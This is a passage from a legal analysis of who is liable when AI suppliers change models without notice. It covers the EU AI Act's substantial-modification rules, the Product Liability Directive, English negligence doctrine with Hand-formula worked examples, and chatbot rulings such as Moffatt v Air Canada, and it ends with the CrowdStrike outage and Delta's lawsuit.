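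A provider therefore has a reason to plan for change. The loan package's maker could write into its assessment that it will move to newer versions of the same model, provided that each one misreads no more than 5% of incomes on a fixed test and does no worse for any group of applicants. Only a version that meets both conditions is a planned change. A statement that the maker "may update the model from time to time" should not count, because it would make every change a planned one and leave the rule with no effect.

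Under a separate exception in Article 43(4), changes to systems that "continue to learn" after sale are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them. *Recital 128* describes such learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". A rented language model does not fit this description well, because its weights stay fixed until the supplier replaces them. The package's maker would do better to rely on the general definition, which excludes any change the provider foresaw or planned, whether or not the system learns.

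The provider's planning also helps the deployer, because the instructions for a high-risk system must describe the changes the provider determined in advance and any software updates the system needs. The Irish bank should therefore learn from them what kinds of change to expect, though not necessarily when.

American law has a more formal version of this for medical devices. Under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, added in 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The maker describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. It can then make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan. The FDA can require the plan to include performance limits and a requirement to give notice if the changed device does not work as intended. Such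 a plan suits a company that intends to retrain its scan-reading software on images from more hospitals. It would suit the loan package less well, because the maker cannot describe in advance a model that another company has not yet built.

The EU rule has some gaps even when everyone plans carefully. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the scores to decide when to raise an alarm on the ward. The first system's maker releases a planned update that makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system may work worse as a result, because its makers tested it on the old scores. Patients face a new danger even though nobody has substantially modified either system.

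Many small changes can also add up to a large one. Schnurr suggests that the authorities could require periodic checks on whether minor updates have together amounted to a substantial modification, but warns that this would add to the cost of compliance. At the Irish bank, five updates that each added 0.8 percentage points to the share of misread incomes would raise it from 4% to 8%. A test that compared each version only with the one before would probably miss all five, so the bank should always compare each new version with its original baseline.

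Providers also test new versions on randomly chosen users. It is unclear whether such a trial on a high-risk system counts as research or as putting a modified system into use, but in both cases a bank in the trial group has its model updated without notice.

In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. Schnurr recommends that the guidelines cover changes to filters and hidden instructions as well as to the model. They would then cover most of the changes that a supplier can still make when a firm uses a pinned version.

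### How a deployer becomes a provider

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. An unannounced update by the supplier does not transfer those duties to the Irish bank, because the bank did not make the change.

The bank could become the provider of a high-risk system through a small decision of its own. Suppose the credit team notices that the message sorter already labels some customers "vulnerable" and starts using the label in loan decisions. The bank has then changed the sorter's purpose to assessing creditworthiness, which makes the bank the provider. Its old baseline is also of little use now, because errors have more serious consequences. Each of the 450 wrong flags a month took up a few minutes of staff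 time when the label only decided who read a letter first, but could now lead the bank to refuse someone a loan.

A bank that builds its own loan scorer through a supplier's API is a provider from the start, with more legal duties than it would have as the deployer of a finished package. Whenever the supplier changes the model, the bank must decide whether its system has undergone a substantial modification and, if so, assess it again. It cannot do that for a change it has not noticed, so it needs regular tests even more than a deployer does.

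### What the model's developer has to disclose

Since August 2025, Article 53 has required developers of general-purpose models to prepare documentation for companies that build AI systems on them, and to keep it up to date. The documentation must explain what the model can and cannot do, and include its release date, acceptable uses, technical requirements and some information about its training data. Offering a model through an API is enough to bring the developer under these rules, according to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*.

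The article does not require advance notice of changes and sets no deadline for updating the documents. A developer could replace a model on Monday, revise the documents later that week and still argue that it had kept them up to date. The developer also does not have to document how a new version performs on any particular customer's task.

The documentation is also limited to system builders, so the loan package's maker is entitled to it but the bank is not. The bank gets the maker's instructions instead, because the package is high-risk. If the bank had bought the message sorter as a finished product, neither provision would entitle it to any information about the model. If it built the sorter itself through the API, it would count as a system builder and could ask the developer for the documentation.

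The package's maker does not always become the provider of a new model when it trains the existing one further. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that neither the Act nor the Commission's guidelines explain who must then make sure that the modified model complies. The documents might continue to describe a model that the package no longer uses.

From December 2027, Article 25(4) will add a stronger duty for high-risk systems, requiring the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The 2026 amendment explicitly lists AI models among the things supplied. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported that lawmakers meant to extend cooperation duties to developers of general-purpose models.

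The article does not mention notice of changes, and Schnurr finds the Act "largely silent" on how companies should tell each other about modifications. But the loan package's maker has a good argument for including notice. A provider cannot reassess a substantially modified system without knowing that somebody modified it, so it needs notice to comply. A supplier might reply that a pinned version and a retirement date are enough, but those would not cover changes to filters and routing.

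The agreement may also be with the wrong company. Schnurr (2026) observes in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* that a maker that rents its model through a cloud company often has no contract with the developer.

When a firm turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one, Article 25(2) requires the original provider to give the firm technical documents, information about known weaknesses and access for testing, unless the provider has clearly stated that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. The credit team that borrowed the "vulnerable" label might find such a statement in the supplier's terms, and would then have all of a provider's duties and much less help in meeting them.

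### Product liability from 9 December 2026

The AI Act provides for fines but does not itself compensate a customer harmed by a changed model. The new Product Liability Directive might entitle them to compensation. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 rules continue to cover older ones. According to the European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive*, the injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. They do not have to prove that anyone was careless. National law still governs claims for breach of contract or for fault, according to the European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024).

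Software counts as a product under the directive even when customers rent it over the internet. The European Union treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer, and a company that develops a product for its own use is also a manufacturer. Therefore, if the Irish bank built its sorter on a rented model, an injured customer could try to sue the bank as well as the model's developer.

Manufacturers have long been able to argue in their defence that a defect appeared only after the product left their hands. The *EU product liability directive 101 chart* explains that this defence now fails if the defect came from an update, or from the lack of one, within the manufacturer's control. A supplier that runs a model on its own computers controls it for as long as anyone uses it, so the defence will seldom help such a supplier. EUbusiness reports that if somebody else modifies a product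 outside the original maker's control, they are liable instead.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not used solely for work, and the loss of personal data files. It does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination. The bank could not use it to recover the cost of answering complaints, and an applicant whom the loan package wrongly refused could not claim under it either.

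Most of the forty extra people whom the sorter misses each month would have no claim for the same reason. A late fee is a financial loss, and distress alone is not a recognised psychological injury. A bereaved customer who became clinically depressed after a series of payment demands might have a claim, but would still have to persuade a court that a sorting program was unsafe and that its error, rather than the bereavement or letters from the bank's staff, caused the illness. The directive is therefore a small risk for a message sorter and a much larger one for software that controls a car or a drug dose.

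If a claim succeeds, the supplier cannot use its contract to limit its liability to the injured customer, for example by capping it at a year's fees. Courts can also order a company to disclose evidence, and will presume the product was defective if the company refuses. A supplier might then have to produce the log of filter and routing changes it had never shown its customers.

A service already on sale before 9 December 2026 may not stay under the old rules. The directive's recitals treat a substantially modified product as newly on the market from the day of the modification, including when a software update makes the change. A silent update in 2027 could therefore bring an older model under the new rules if the change is large enough, but the courts have yet to decide how large it must be.

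Each EU country has until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and the details can differ. For example, a country may hold manufacturers liable even for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, while other countries allow this as a defence. If a country is late, a claimant generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company, although courts must read existing national law in line with it as far as possible. A firm that operates in several countries therefore has to check each country's statute and the date it took effect.

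The directive does not apply in Great Britain, where product claims still come under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. It is doubtful whether that Act covers software supplied over the internet. The UK lender's customers would be more likely to sue the lender itself for breach of contract or negligence.

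## Air Canada's chatbot and the standard of care in negligence

A customer who sues the UK lender in negligence has to prove that the lender was careless, so the court must decide how much care would have been enough. The best-known ruling on a firm's automated answers is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal considered a chatbot that had given a passenger wrong advice. Nobody suggested that a supplier had changed the chatbot without notice, so the ruling covers only part of the lender's question.

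### The bereavement fare

On 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died in Ontario, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot said that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after the trip.

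Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied for the refund on 17 November, within the 90 days. The following February an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The employee said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot, but the airline still refused the refund.

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called it "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. Air Canada also said Moffatt could have found the correct policy elsewhere on the site. Rivers saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of a company's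 website against another. The airline also tried to rely on its contract terms but never produced them.

Rivers found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly making a false or misleading statement that someone reasonably relies on to their loss. He ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, C$812.02 in total.

A firm that argues its chatbot is a separate party can expect other courts and tribunals to reject the argument too. The case is much less helpful on what counts as reasonable care. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken enough care to make the chatbot accurate, but the airline had not told him what kind of chatbot it was or how it had been tested. Moffatt used the chatbot 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it may have been an older kind that chose from prepared replies.

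If Air Canada had tested the chatbot every week and a supplier had changed it the night before Moffatt's question, the airline might have had a defence, because Rivers described the duty as one of reasonable care, not a guarantee that every answer would be right. Air Canada would have needed evidence of its tests, and it provided none in the actual case.

The ruling also has little authority and does not bind any other court. The tribunal operates online and handles certain claims of up to C$5,000, according to Alexander Holburn's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal*. Rivers decided the case on written submissions. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. CBA National's *Proving AI's misrepresentation* says small claims courts probably won't set the rules on AI and corporate liability.

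The lender's message sorter also differs from the chatbot in that it gives customers no information. A bereaved customer whose message goes into the wrong queue has not relied on a false statement, so the customer's claim would be for ordinary negligence in handling the message.

### Duty, breach, causation and loss

In England, someone who claims in negligence has to prove four things:

1. The firm owed them a duty of care.
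2. The firm broke that duty by taking less care than a reasonable firm would have taken.
3. The breach caused their loss.
4. The loss was foreseeable and of a kind that the law compensates.

American courts use much the same elements, though the details vary by state, as Lawfare explains.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group backed by the Ministry of Justice that explains how English law is likely to deal with new technology, expects these rules to be adequate for AI. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted its final statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, which the taskforce published on 7 July 2026 (Freshfields, *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026). The statement does not bind judges, but Mishcon de Reya expects courts to consider it when such claims reach them (*AI and liability*, 2026).

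Duty is difficult to establish for most of the lender's customers because their loss is purely financial, with no injury or damage to property. English courts are wary of such claims because one careless act can cost a very large number of people money. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, accepted that a bank could owe a duty to someone who relied on its careless credit reference, if the bank had assumed responsibility for it. The bank was not liable because it had given the reference "without responsibility". The taskforce's draft took the same approach to financial loss from AI, requiring a special relationship and an assumption of responsibility, according to HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement*.

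The lender's customers have a contract with it, and the Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires a business that provides a service to a consumer to use reasonable care and skill. A customer can therefore claim for a careless service without proving a separate duty in negligence, although the lender might argue that sorting post is not part of the service. A daughter who writes to report her father's death may have no contract with the lender, but she would have a better case if its website promised that a specialist team would deal with such messages.

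Causation can defeat a claim even if the lender was plainly careless. Suppose a harmful update goes unnoticed for six months, when proper testing would have exposed it after one. Even with proper testing, the model would have missed 40 extra customers in the first month, so only the 200 it missed in the next five months can blame the lack of testing.

It may be hard to tell who those 200 are. The updated model misses 80 vulnerable customers a month, up from 40. If it misses everyone the old model would have missed, plus 40 others, each of the 80 has a 50% chance of being one of the extra 40. A claimant has to show that this is more likely than not, so 50% is just too low. A customer could strengthen their claim by having an expert run their message through the old model, if the supplier still offers it. If a safety filter caused the failure, the lender's error log would probably settle the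 matter.

The lender should not assume that missing evidence will defeat the claim. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the taskforce suggests that a court could draw inferences, or treat a claimant's evidence more generously, if the defendant's failure to keep information contributed to the uncertainty. The taskforce also thinks simulations that compare different inputs or safeguards could be useful.

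A customer might become clinically depressed after the lender and two other creditors send careless payment demands, even though no single firm's letters were necessary or sufficient to cause the illness. The customer may then need to prove only that the lender's carelessness made a material contribution to the illness. Mishcon de Reya report that the taskforce sees no reason in principle why this approach could not apply to harm from AI. Distress that falls short of a recognised illness does not normally support a negligence claim.

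### How English courts weigh a risk

English judges decide whether a firm took reasonable care by considering how likely the harm was, how serious it would be and how much trouble it would take to prevent. They rarely put figures on any of these.

In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball hit a woman in the road outside a cricket ground. Batsmen had hit balls out of the ground only about six times in 30 years, and the House of Lords held that the club was not negligent in ignoring such a small risk. In *Latimer v AEC* (1953), a flood left a factory floor slippery. The owner spread all the sawdust it had, but a worker slipped on an untreated patch. The Lords held that a reasonable employer would not have closed the factory.

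A firm may need to take more care with people who are easier to hurt. In *Paris v Stepney Borough Council* (1951), a garage worker with one good eye lost the sight of it when a chip of metal flew into it. The Lords held that his employer should have given him goggles, even if it did not need to give them to workers with two good eyes, because the same accident would do him far more harm. In *Haley v London Electricity Board* (1965), workmen guarded a trench with a long-handled hammer, which a blind man's stick missed. Only about one person in 500 was blind, but the Lords held that the workmen should have expected blind people to use the pavement.

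One in ten of the messages the lender receives comes from a vulnerable customer, and the lender bought the sorter to find those messages. The lender could hardly argue that a reasonable firm would have considered only the average customer.

### The Hand formula

Judge Learned Hand of a US federal appeals court put the same considerations into a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). In January 1944 a tug's crew moved the mooring lines of some barges in New York harbour. One barge, the *Anna C*, broke loose, hit a tanker and sank with a cargo of flour. Its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours, so nobody was aboard to notice that it was leaking and call for help.

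Hand reasoned that the barge owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it did (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who leaves out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

He gave no figures for the *Anna C*. The court held that in a crowded wartime harbour, where tugs were constantly moving barges, it was fair to expect an attendant aboard during working hours.

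The lender can use its own figures. Suppose a testing programme costs £36,000 a year, mostly for an employee who labels new messages, reads samples from the ordinary queue and follows up alarms, and that it shortens a fault from six months to one. The lender estimates a 50% chance each year of one harmful update, which would make the model miss 40 more customers a month, each of whom would lose £500.

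If the update happens, the programme prevents five months of harm, or 5 × 40 × £500 = £100,000. The chance of an update is 50%, so the expected saving is £50,000 a year. This is more than the £36,000 cost, so by Hand's formula the lender should pay for the testing. If each customer would lose only £250, the expected saving falls to £25,000 and the lender is not negligent if it skips the testing. The expected saving equals the cost when each customer would lose £360.

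| Loss per customer | Yearly chance of a harmful update | Months of harm avoided | Expected loss avoided | More than £36,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £500 | 50% | 5 | £50,000 | Yes |
| £250 | 50% | 5 | £25,000 | No |
| £500 | 30% | 5 | £30,000 | No |
| £500 | 50% | 3 | £30,000 | No |
| £250 | 100% | 5 | £50,000 | Yes |

Nobody knows these inputs precisely, least of all a lender that has never tested its model. Experts for the customer and the lender could each choose defensible numbers and reach opposite conclusions. The calculation is still worth doing because it shows which assumption the answer depends on.

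The result also depends on which precaution the lender puts into the formula. Suppose half of all harmful updates involve a filter that returns no label, and an alert for unlabelled messages costs £1,000 a year. The alert would shorten such a fault from six months to a day or two. Even at a loss of £250 per customer, it would avoid losses of nearly 0.25 × 6 × 40 × £250 = £15,000 a year. A lender without the alert would be negligent by Hand's formula at either level of loss.

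However, once the alert is running, the £36,000 programme would add protection only against the half of harmful updates that the alert misses. Even at £500 a customer, that would prevent £25,000 of losses a year, less than the programme costs. The lender could reasonably choose something cheaper, such as rerunning its 550 stored messages every week, but it would struggle to justify not testing for those updates at all.

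### What the formula leaves out

An average loss of £500 can result from very different outcomes. All 40 customers might lose about £500 in fees and interest, or 39 might lose £100 each and one might lose £16,100 because nobody read their letter about an eviction in time. The formula gives the same result in both cases, but after *Paris* an English court would probably expect more care from a lender that knew about the second possibility. Illness and distress are also hard to include, because any sum the lender assigns to them is largely arbitrary.

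The formula also adds up costs and losses regardless of who bears them. At £250 a customer, the lender saves £36,000 by not testing and its customers lose £25,000. But £250 means much more to someone behind on a loan than to a lender, and the customers never agreed to the exchange. In *Bolton v Stone*, Lord Reid doubted that the difficulty of precautions should count at all once a risk was substantial. He thought that a club that couldn't play cricket on its ground without such a risk should not play there.

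A claimant's lawyer might also point out that £36,000 would pay for roughly one full-time employee, about what the lender would need to sort all its messages by hand. The lender would then have to explain why it spent nothing on testing and kept the model. A good answer might be that people make more mistakes. If the model finds 96% of vulnerable customers and tired staff find 90%, going back to staff would miss 60 more of them a month. A&O Shearman note that the taskforce thinks professionals could sometimes be negligent for failing to use AI.

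### When most firms do the same

The lender could cite the Bank of England's survey, in which 81% of UK financial firms said they rely mainly on their suppliers' safety assurances. Common practice is useful evidence of what is reasonable, but a court can decide that a whole industry has been careless.

Hand dealt with this in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 two tugs towing coal barges up the American east coast ran into a gale, and each lost a barge. Radio weather forecasts would have persuaded the tugs' masters to take shelter, but neither tug had a working receiver. Only one tug company supplied radios at the time. The court still held the owners responsible, because a receiver was cheap and could save a ship. Hand accepted that common practice often amounts to reasonable care, but wrote that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse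 their omission".

English courts give more weight to professional practice. Under *Bolam v Friern Hospital* (1957), a doctor who follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts is not normally negligent. The House of Lords added in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) that the practice must have a logical basis. A Hong Kong case, *Edward Wong Finance v Johnson Stokes & Master* (1984), is closer to the lender's position. Solicitors there routinely handed a buyer's money to the seller's solicitor, who promised to send the documents later. In this case, the seller's solicitor disappeared with the money. The Privy Council, which hears final appeals from some Commonwealth countries and British territories, held that the buyer's solicitors had been negligent despite following normal practice, because the risk was obvious and easy to avoid.

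An alert for unlabelled messages is rather like a radio on a tug in that it costs little, uses existing technology and warns of a danger the owner cannot prevent. A weekly test costs more, so the lender has a better argument that a reasonable firm might test monthly instead.

The standard will also change as firms learn more. The taskforce expects courts to look at industry guidance, expert evidence, and how the firm chose and tested its model. It considers a firm likely to be in breach if it fails to investigate a new or untried system before using it, or fails to oversee what the system produces.

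A Chinese court recently gave industry practice more weight. A chatbot had given a user wrong information, insisted on it, and promised to pay ¥100,000 if it turned out to be wrong. The user sued the company that developed and ran the chatbot. The Hangzhou Internet Court rejected the claim, and neither side appealed. Song and Wang date the judgment to December 2025, while Gowling WLG's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case* dates it to January 2026. Song and Wang explain that the company had met its duty of care partly by using accuracy measures common in the industry and warning users about mistakes.

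The warning is easier to defend there than it would be at the lender, because someone chatting with an AI system can read the warning and check the answer. A customer who writes to a lender about a bereavement may not know that a model will sort the message.

### Relying on a competent supplier

A firm that hires a competent specialist is often entitled to trust the specialist's work. In *Haseldine v Daw* (1941), a lift in a block of flats fell because engineers had repaired it badly. The Court of Appeal held that the owner was not liable to the injured visitor, because he knew nothing about lifts and had hired a competent firm. In *Woodward v Mayor of Hastings* (1945), a pupil slipped on a school step that a cleaner had left icy. The court held that those in charge of the school could not escape liability by blaming the cleaner, partly because anyone can see whether a step is icy.

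The supplier's chips and weights resemble the lift. The lender can't inspect the supplier's serving software, so if a fault in it makes the model produce the wrong word, the lender has some excuse for having trusted the people who wrote it. Counting unlabelled messages or checking a sample by hand is more like looking at the step, because it takes no special knowledge of AI. The lender's excuse also weakens once staff start reporting missed customers. Abarca similarly relied on a supplier's assurances at TSB when he had grounds to question them.

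A firm that owes a non-delegable duty can give the work to someone else but stays liable if they do it carelessly. Employers owe such a duty to provide a safe system of work, and hospitals owe one to their patients. The taskforce concludes that an NHS trust could be liable for a fault in a diagnostic tool bought from another company, even if the trust had taken all reasonable steps. Whittaker makes the same point in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* about a trust that blames the tool's developer. Mills & Reeve's *UKJT issues final legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) explains that the trust could then ask the developer to contribute to the damages.

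The lender probably does not owe its customers a duty of this kind in negligence. *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013) concerned a pupil who was badly injured in a swimming lesson run by a contractor. The Supreme Court held that such duties are owed mainly to people in the defendant's care, such as pupils, patients and prisoners. A bereaved borrower is vulnerable but not in the lender's care in that sense.

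A contract may make a firm liable even if the firm itself took reasonable care. In *Wong Mee Wan v Kwan Kin Travel Services* (1995), a tourist died when a subcontractor's employee drove a speedboat carelessly. The tour company was not at fault in choosing the subcontractor, but the Privy Council held it liable because it had promised to provide the trip, which included a promise that whoever ran it would take reasonable care. If the lender has promised to deal with customers' messages, it may be liable for a supplier's carelessness in sorting them. A customer would still have to show that the supplier was careless, and releasing an update that improved the model overall but harmed one group might not be careless.

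Customers will also find it easier to sue the lender than the model's developer. The taskforce thinks a developer is unlikely to owe a duty of care for unforeseeable or poorly tested uses of a general-purpose model. A company that builds a specialised application is more exposed to liability, especially if it has sent out updates to deal with known risks, which a court may see as assuming responsibility. A&O Shearman worry that this could discourage companies from fixing problems, but expect the danger of leaving a known fault in place to outweigh that concern.

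An AI system is not a legal person, so the lender cannot be liable for the model's conduct in the way that it is for an employee's. But the lender would normally be liable if its employee was careless in choosing to treat unlabelled messages as ordinary.

### Rulings from 2025 and 2026

In *Ayinde v Haringey* (June 2025), the English High Court considered two cases in which lawyers had cited judgments that did not exist. In one, a solicitor had relied on research by his client, who had used AI, and 18 of the 45 judgments cited were invented. The court said that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against reliable sources, and that this also applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's research. The court was enforcing lawyers' duties to the court, not deciding a negligence claim, but a judge could easily apply the same reasoning to a manager who accepted a supplier's figures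 unchecked.

A German case resembles Moffatt's more closely. In April 2025 the chatbot on a cosmetic clinic's website wrongly described the clinic's two managing directors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. A consumer association complained, and the clinic switched the chatbot off and had it reprogrammed. The clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that an outside firm had trained it only on accurate text. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected both arguments on 12 May 2026 (Eckert, 2026, *Liability for AI*). It held that the chatbot was not a third party and that its false answers were the clinic's own misleading commercial acts.

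DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) treats the German and Canadian decisions as early signs that judges will not distinguish a chatbot's statements from ordinary text on a website. The legal bases differ, though. Moffatt had to show carelessness and won damages. The German association sought an order to stop the false statements, and German unfair competition law did not require it to prove fault. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the German judgment was not final in June 2026 because the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

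The court also explained why the clinic would have lost even if liability had depended on its care. Patients were bound to ask about the doctors' qualifications, and a careful operator would have realised that the chatbot might invent an answer. The clinic had fixed the problem easily after the complaint, so it could have fixed it before launch. In a negligence case, however, a quick repair shows that a precaution was possible, but not that a reasonable firm would have thought of it earlier.

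On 28 May 2026 a Munich court held Google directly liable for an AI-generated search summary that falsely described a publisher as running subscription scams, according to *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026). The headnotes to LG München I (2026) describe such summaries as Google's own content rather than search results. Google built and ran the system itself, so the court did not have to consider the liability of a firm that uses a supplier's model.

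If a silent update made the lender's own chatbot give false advice, a German court could immediately order the lender to stop, however good its tests were. Timing would matter much more in a negligence claim for damages. A customer misled an hour after the update might be unable to show that the lender was careless, but one given the same answer three months later could argue that the lender should have noticed the problem by then.

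## The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

The best-documented case of a supplier sending an update without warning involves ordinary security software; none of the chatbot rulings concerned such an update. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, sent its customers an automatic update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers (Croft, 2025, *Class action filed against Delta Air Lines for CrowdStrike outage*). Airlines, banks and hospitals lost the use of their systems. Gizmodo cites an estimate that the outage cost the 500 largest US companies $5.4 billion. More than two years later, courts are still deciding who has to pay.

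### What CrowdStrike sent

CrowdStrike's Falcon software includes a program called the sensor, which runs on each customer's computers and looks for signs of an attack. It works in the kernel, the core of Windows, and loads early when the computer starts. CrowdStrike releases new versions of the sensor, which contain new code and go through long testing, including Microsoft's certification. Between versions, it sends small files called Rapid Response Content that give the sensor new patterns to look for. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) classifies these files as configuration data, not code.

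The fault had been on customers' computers for about five months. In February 2024, version 7.11 of the sensor added a way to detect attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange data. CrowdStrike's definition of the new patterns listed 21 pieces of information to check, but the sensor supplied only 20. All 12 automated test cases had a wildcard, which accepts any value, in the 21st position, so the sensor never looked for the missing item. The first patterns CrowdStrike sent to customers had the same wildcard.

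One of two new patterns sent on 19 July required a specific value in the 21st position. When the sensor looked for that value, it read past the end of its list and crashed. Because the sensor runs in the kernel, Windows crashed too. CrowdStrike's automatic checker had approved the pattern on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 items. The company had stress-tested the detection method when it was new, but its procedures did not require the same test for every later pattern. CrowdStrike also sent the file to all its customers at once.

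CrowdStrike released the update file at 04:09 UTC, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), and withdrew it 78 minutes later. The withdrawal protected computers that had not yet received the file. Many of the others crashed each time they restarted, before they could download the correction, so staff had to delete the file by hand. It took until 29 July for about 99% of the sensors to be back online.

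### Why an older version did not help

Customers could keep their computers one or two versions behind the latest sensor so that others would find the bugs first, but this choice applied only to the sensor's code. CrowdStrike sent the content files separately, and customers two versions behind received the faulty one as quickly as everyone else. By July even those customers normally had a version later than 7.11, so their sensors had the fault as well.

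Pinning an AI model gives similar partial protection, because the pin does not cover filters, tools or serving software. In both industries, suppliers may treat smaller changes as harmless because they do not alter the main product.

The sensor's old code did no damage until a new file used it. The lender's software has a similar hidden fault. It puts unlabelled messages in the ordinary queue, which does no harm until the supplier tightens a filter and the model starts returning empty answers. Rerunning the approval tests would reveal this only if one of them made the model return nothing. The lender can test for it in a few minutes, without the supplier's help, by feeding its software an empty answer.

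### Delta's claims against CrowdStrike

Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. It estimated its lost revenue and extra costs at $550 million, partly offset by $50 million saved on fuel. On 25 October 2024 it sued CrowdStrike in Georgia. The complaint alleges that CrowdStrike "cut corners" and avoided the testing it advertised, according to ABC News' *Delta sues cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike over tech outage that canceled flights*. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports that Delta also complained that CrowdStrike had installed the update without Delta's knowledge or consent.

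On 16 May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed Delta to pursue much of the case:

- **Gross negligence.** In Georgia this means a failure to take even the slight care that a careless person would take. Ellerbe relied on Delta's allegation that a test on "one computer" would have revealed the error, and on a public admission by CrowdStrike's president that the company had done something "horribly wrong", according to The Star's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025).
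- **Computer trespass.** CrowdStrike replied that its subscription agreement authorised it to update Delta's systems. The court found Delta's allegations of unauthorised access sufficient for the claim to continue, ch-aviation reports.
- **Fraud, in a narrower form.** Delta can try to prove that CrowdStrike falsely promised not to introduce an "unauthorized back door" into its computers.

Delta's lawsuit against CrowdStrike no longer includes claims about a defective product or deceptive business practices, according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*.

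Delta has not yet proved anything. A judge considering a motion to dismiss assumes that the claimant's allegations are true, and AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage* reports that Ellerbe called the standards "indulgent". CrowdStrike's own report makes the allegation about one computer plausible, because the file crashed machines in the same way all over the world. But CrowdStrike can argue that it took some care. It had a checker, automated tests and a stress test, though all of them missed the same wrong assumption.

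The difference between ordinary and gross negligence could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. According to Fortune's *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024), CrowdStrike's lawyer put the company's liability at less than $10 million, which is at most 2% of what Delta says it lost. Georgia courts generally do not let a company use a contract to limit its liability for gross negligence, so Delta may be able to avoid the contract's cap by proving it. Transportation Today, whose account favours CrowdStrike, says the ruling suggests that the cap will apply anyway. In its report for the quarter to 30 April 2026, CrowdStrike said the case was still in discovery, when each side must hand over evidence.

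The lender would find it harder to use either of Delta's main claims against an AI supplier. Computer trespass concerns interference with the customer's own machines, and a supplier that changes a rented model changes only its own. Gross negligence is harder to show when the fault is that a model gives worse answers. CrowdStrike could have found its error on any computer with the right sensor, but an AI supplier would have needed several hundred messages like the lender's to discover that misses had doubled. Few judges would say that a test specific to one customer is part of the minimal care expected of even a careless company. The lender could probably recover no more than the supplier's standard liability cap, which might be a few hundred dollars.

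### The dispute about Delta's recovery

CrowdStrike's main reply is that Delta made its own losses worse. Koenig (2024), in *Delta still hasn't totally recovered from the CrowdStrike outage*, reported that disruption at many US airlines eased the day after the outage, while Delta was still struggling on the fourth day. CrowdStrike and Microsoft said Delta had refused or ignored their offers of help. Delta's lawyer, David Boies, answered that for the first 65 hours CrowdStrike had only referred the airline to a public web page, and that a later automated fix contained a second bug. CrowdStrike disputed this timeline, saying its chief executive had contacted a Delta director, according to Fortune (2024).

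The comparison with other airlines is good evidence but not conclusive. Delta may have had more affected computers, or run more important systems on them. It said at the time that its software for tracking crews could not keep up with the number of changes, so restarting the computers was only part of the job. A court would have to separate the losses that any airline would have suffered from those that Delta could reasonably have avoided. If half of the $500 million came from an unreasonably slow recovery, Delta could be awarded at most $250 million even without a cap.

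An AI supplier could make the same argument against a lender that left a faulty model running for months after its own staff had noticed the extra misses.

### Passengers and the transport department

Some Delta passengers sued CrowdStrike, although they had no contract with it. In June 2025 a federal court in Texas dismissed their claims because the Airline Deregulation Act bars state-law claims related to airline services, as CrowdStrike (2025) announced. The passengers therefore got nothing from CrowdStrike for the hotels, replacement flights and medication they had paid for, or for the work they had missed, according to Bloomberg Tax's *CrowdStrike Defeats Air Traveler Class Action Over Mass Outage* (2025).

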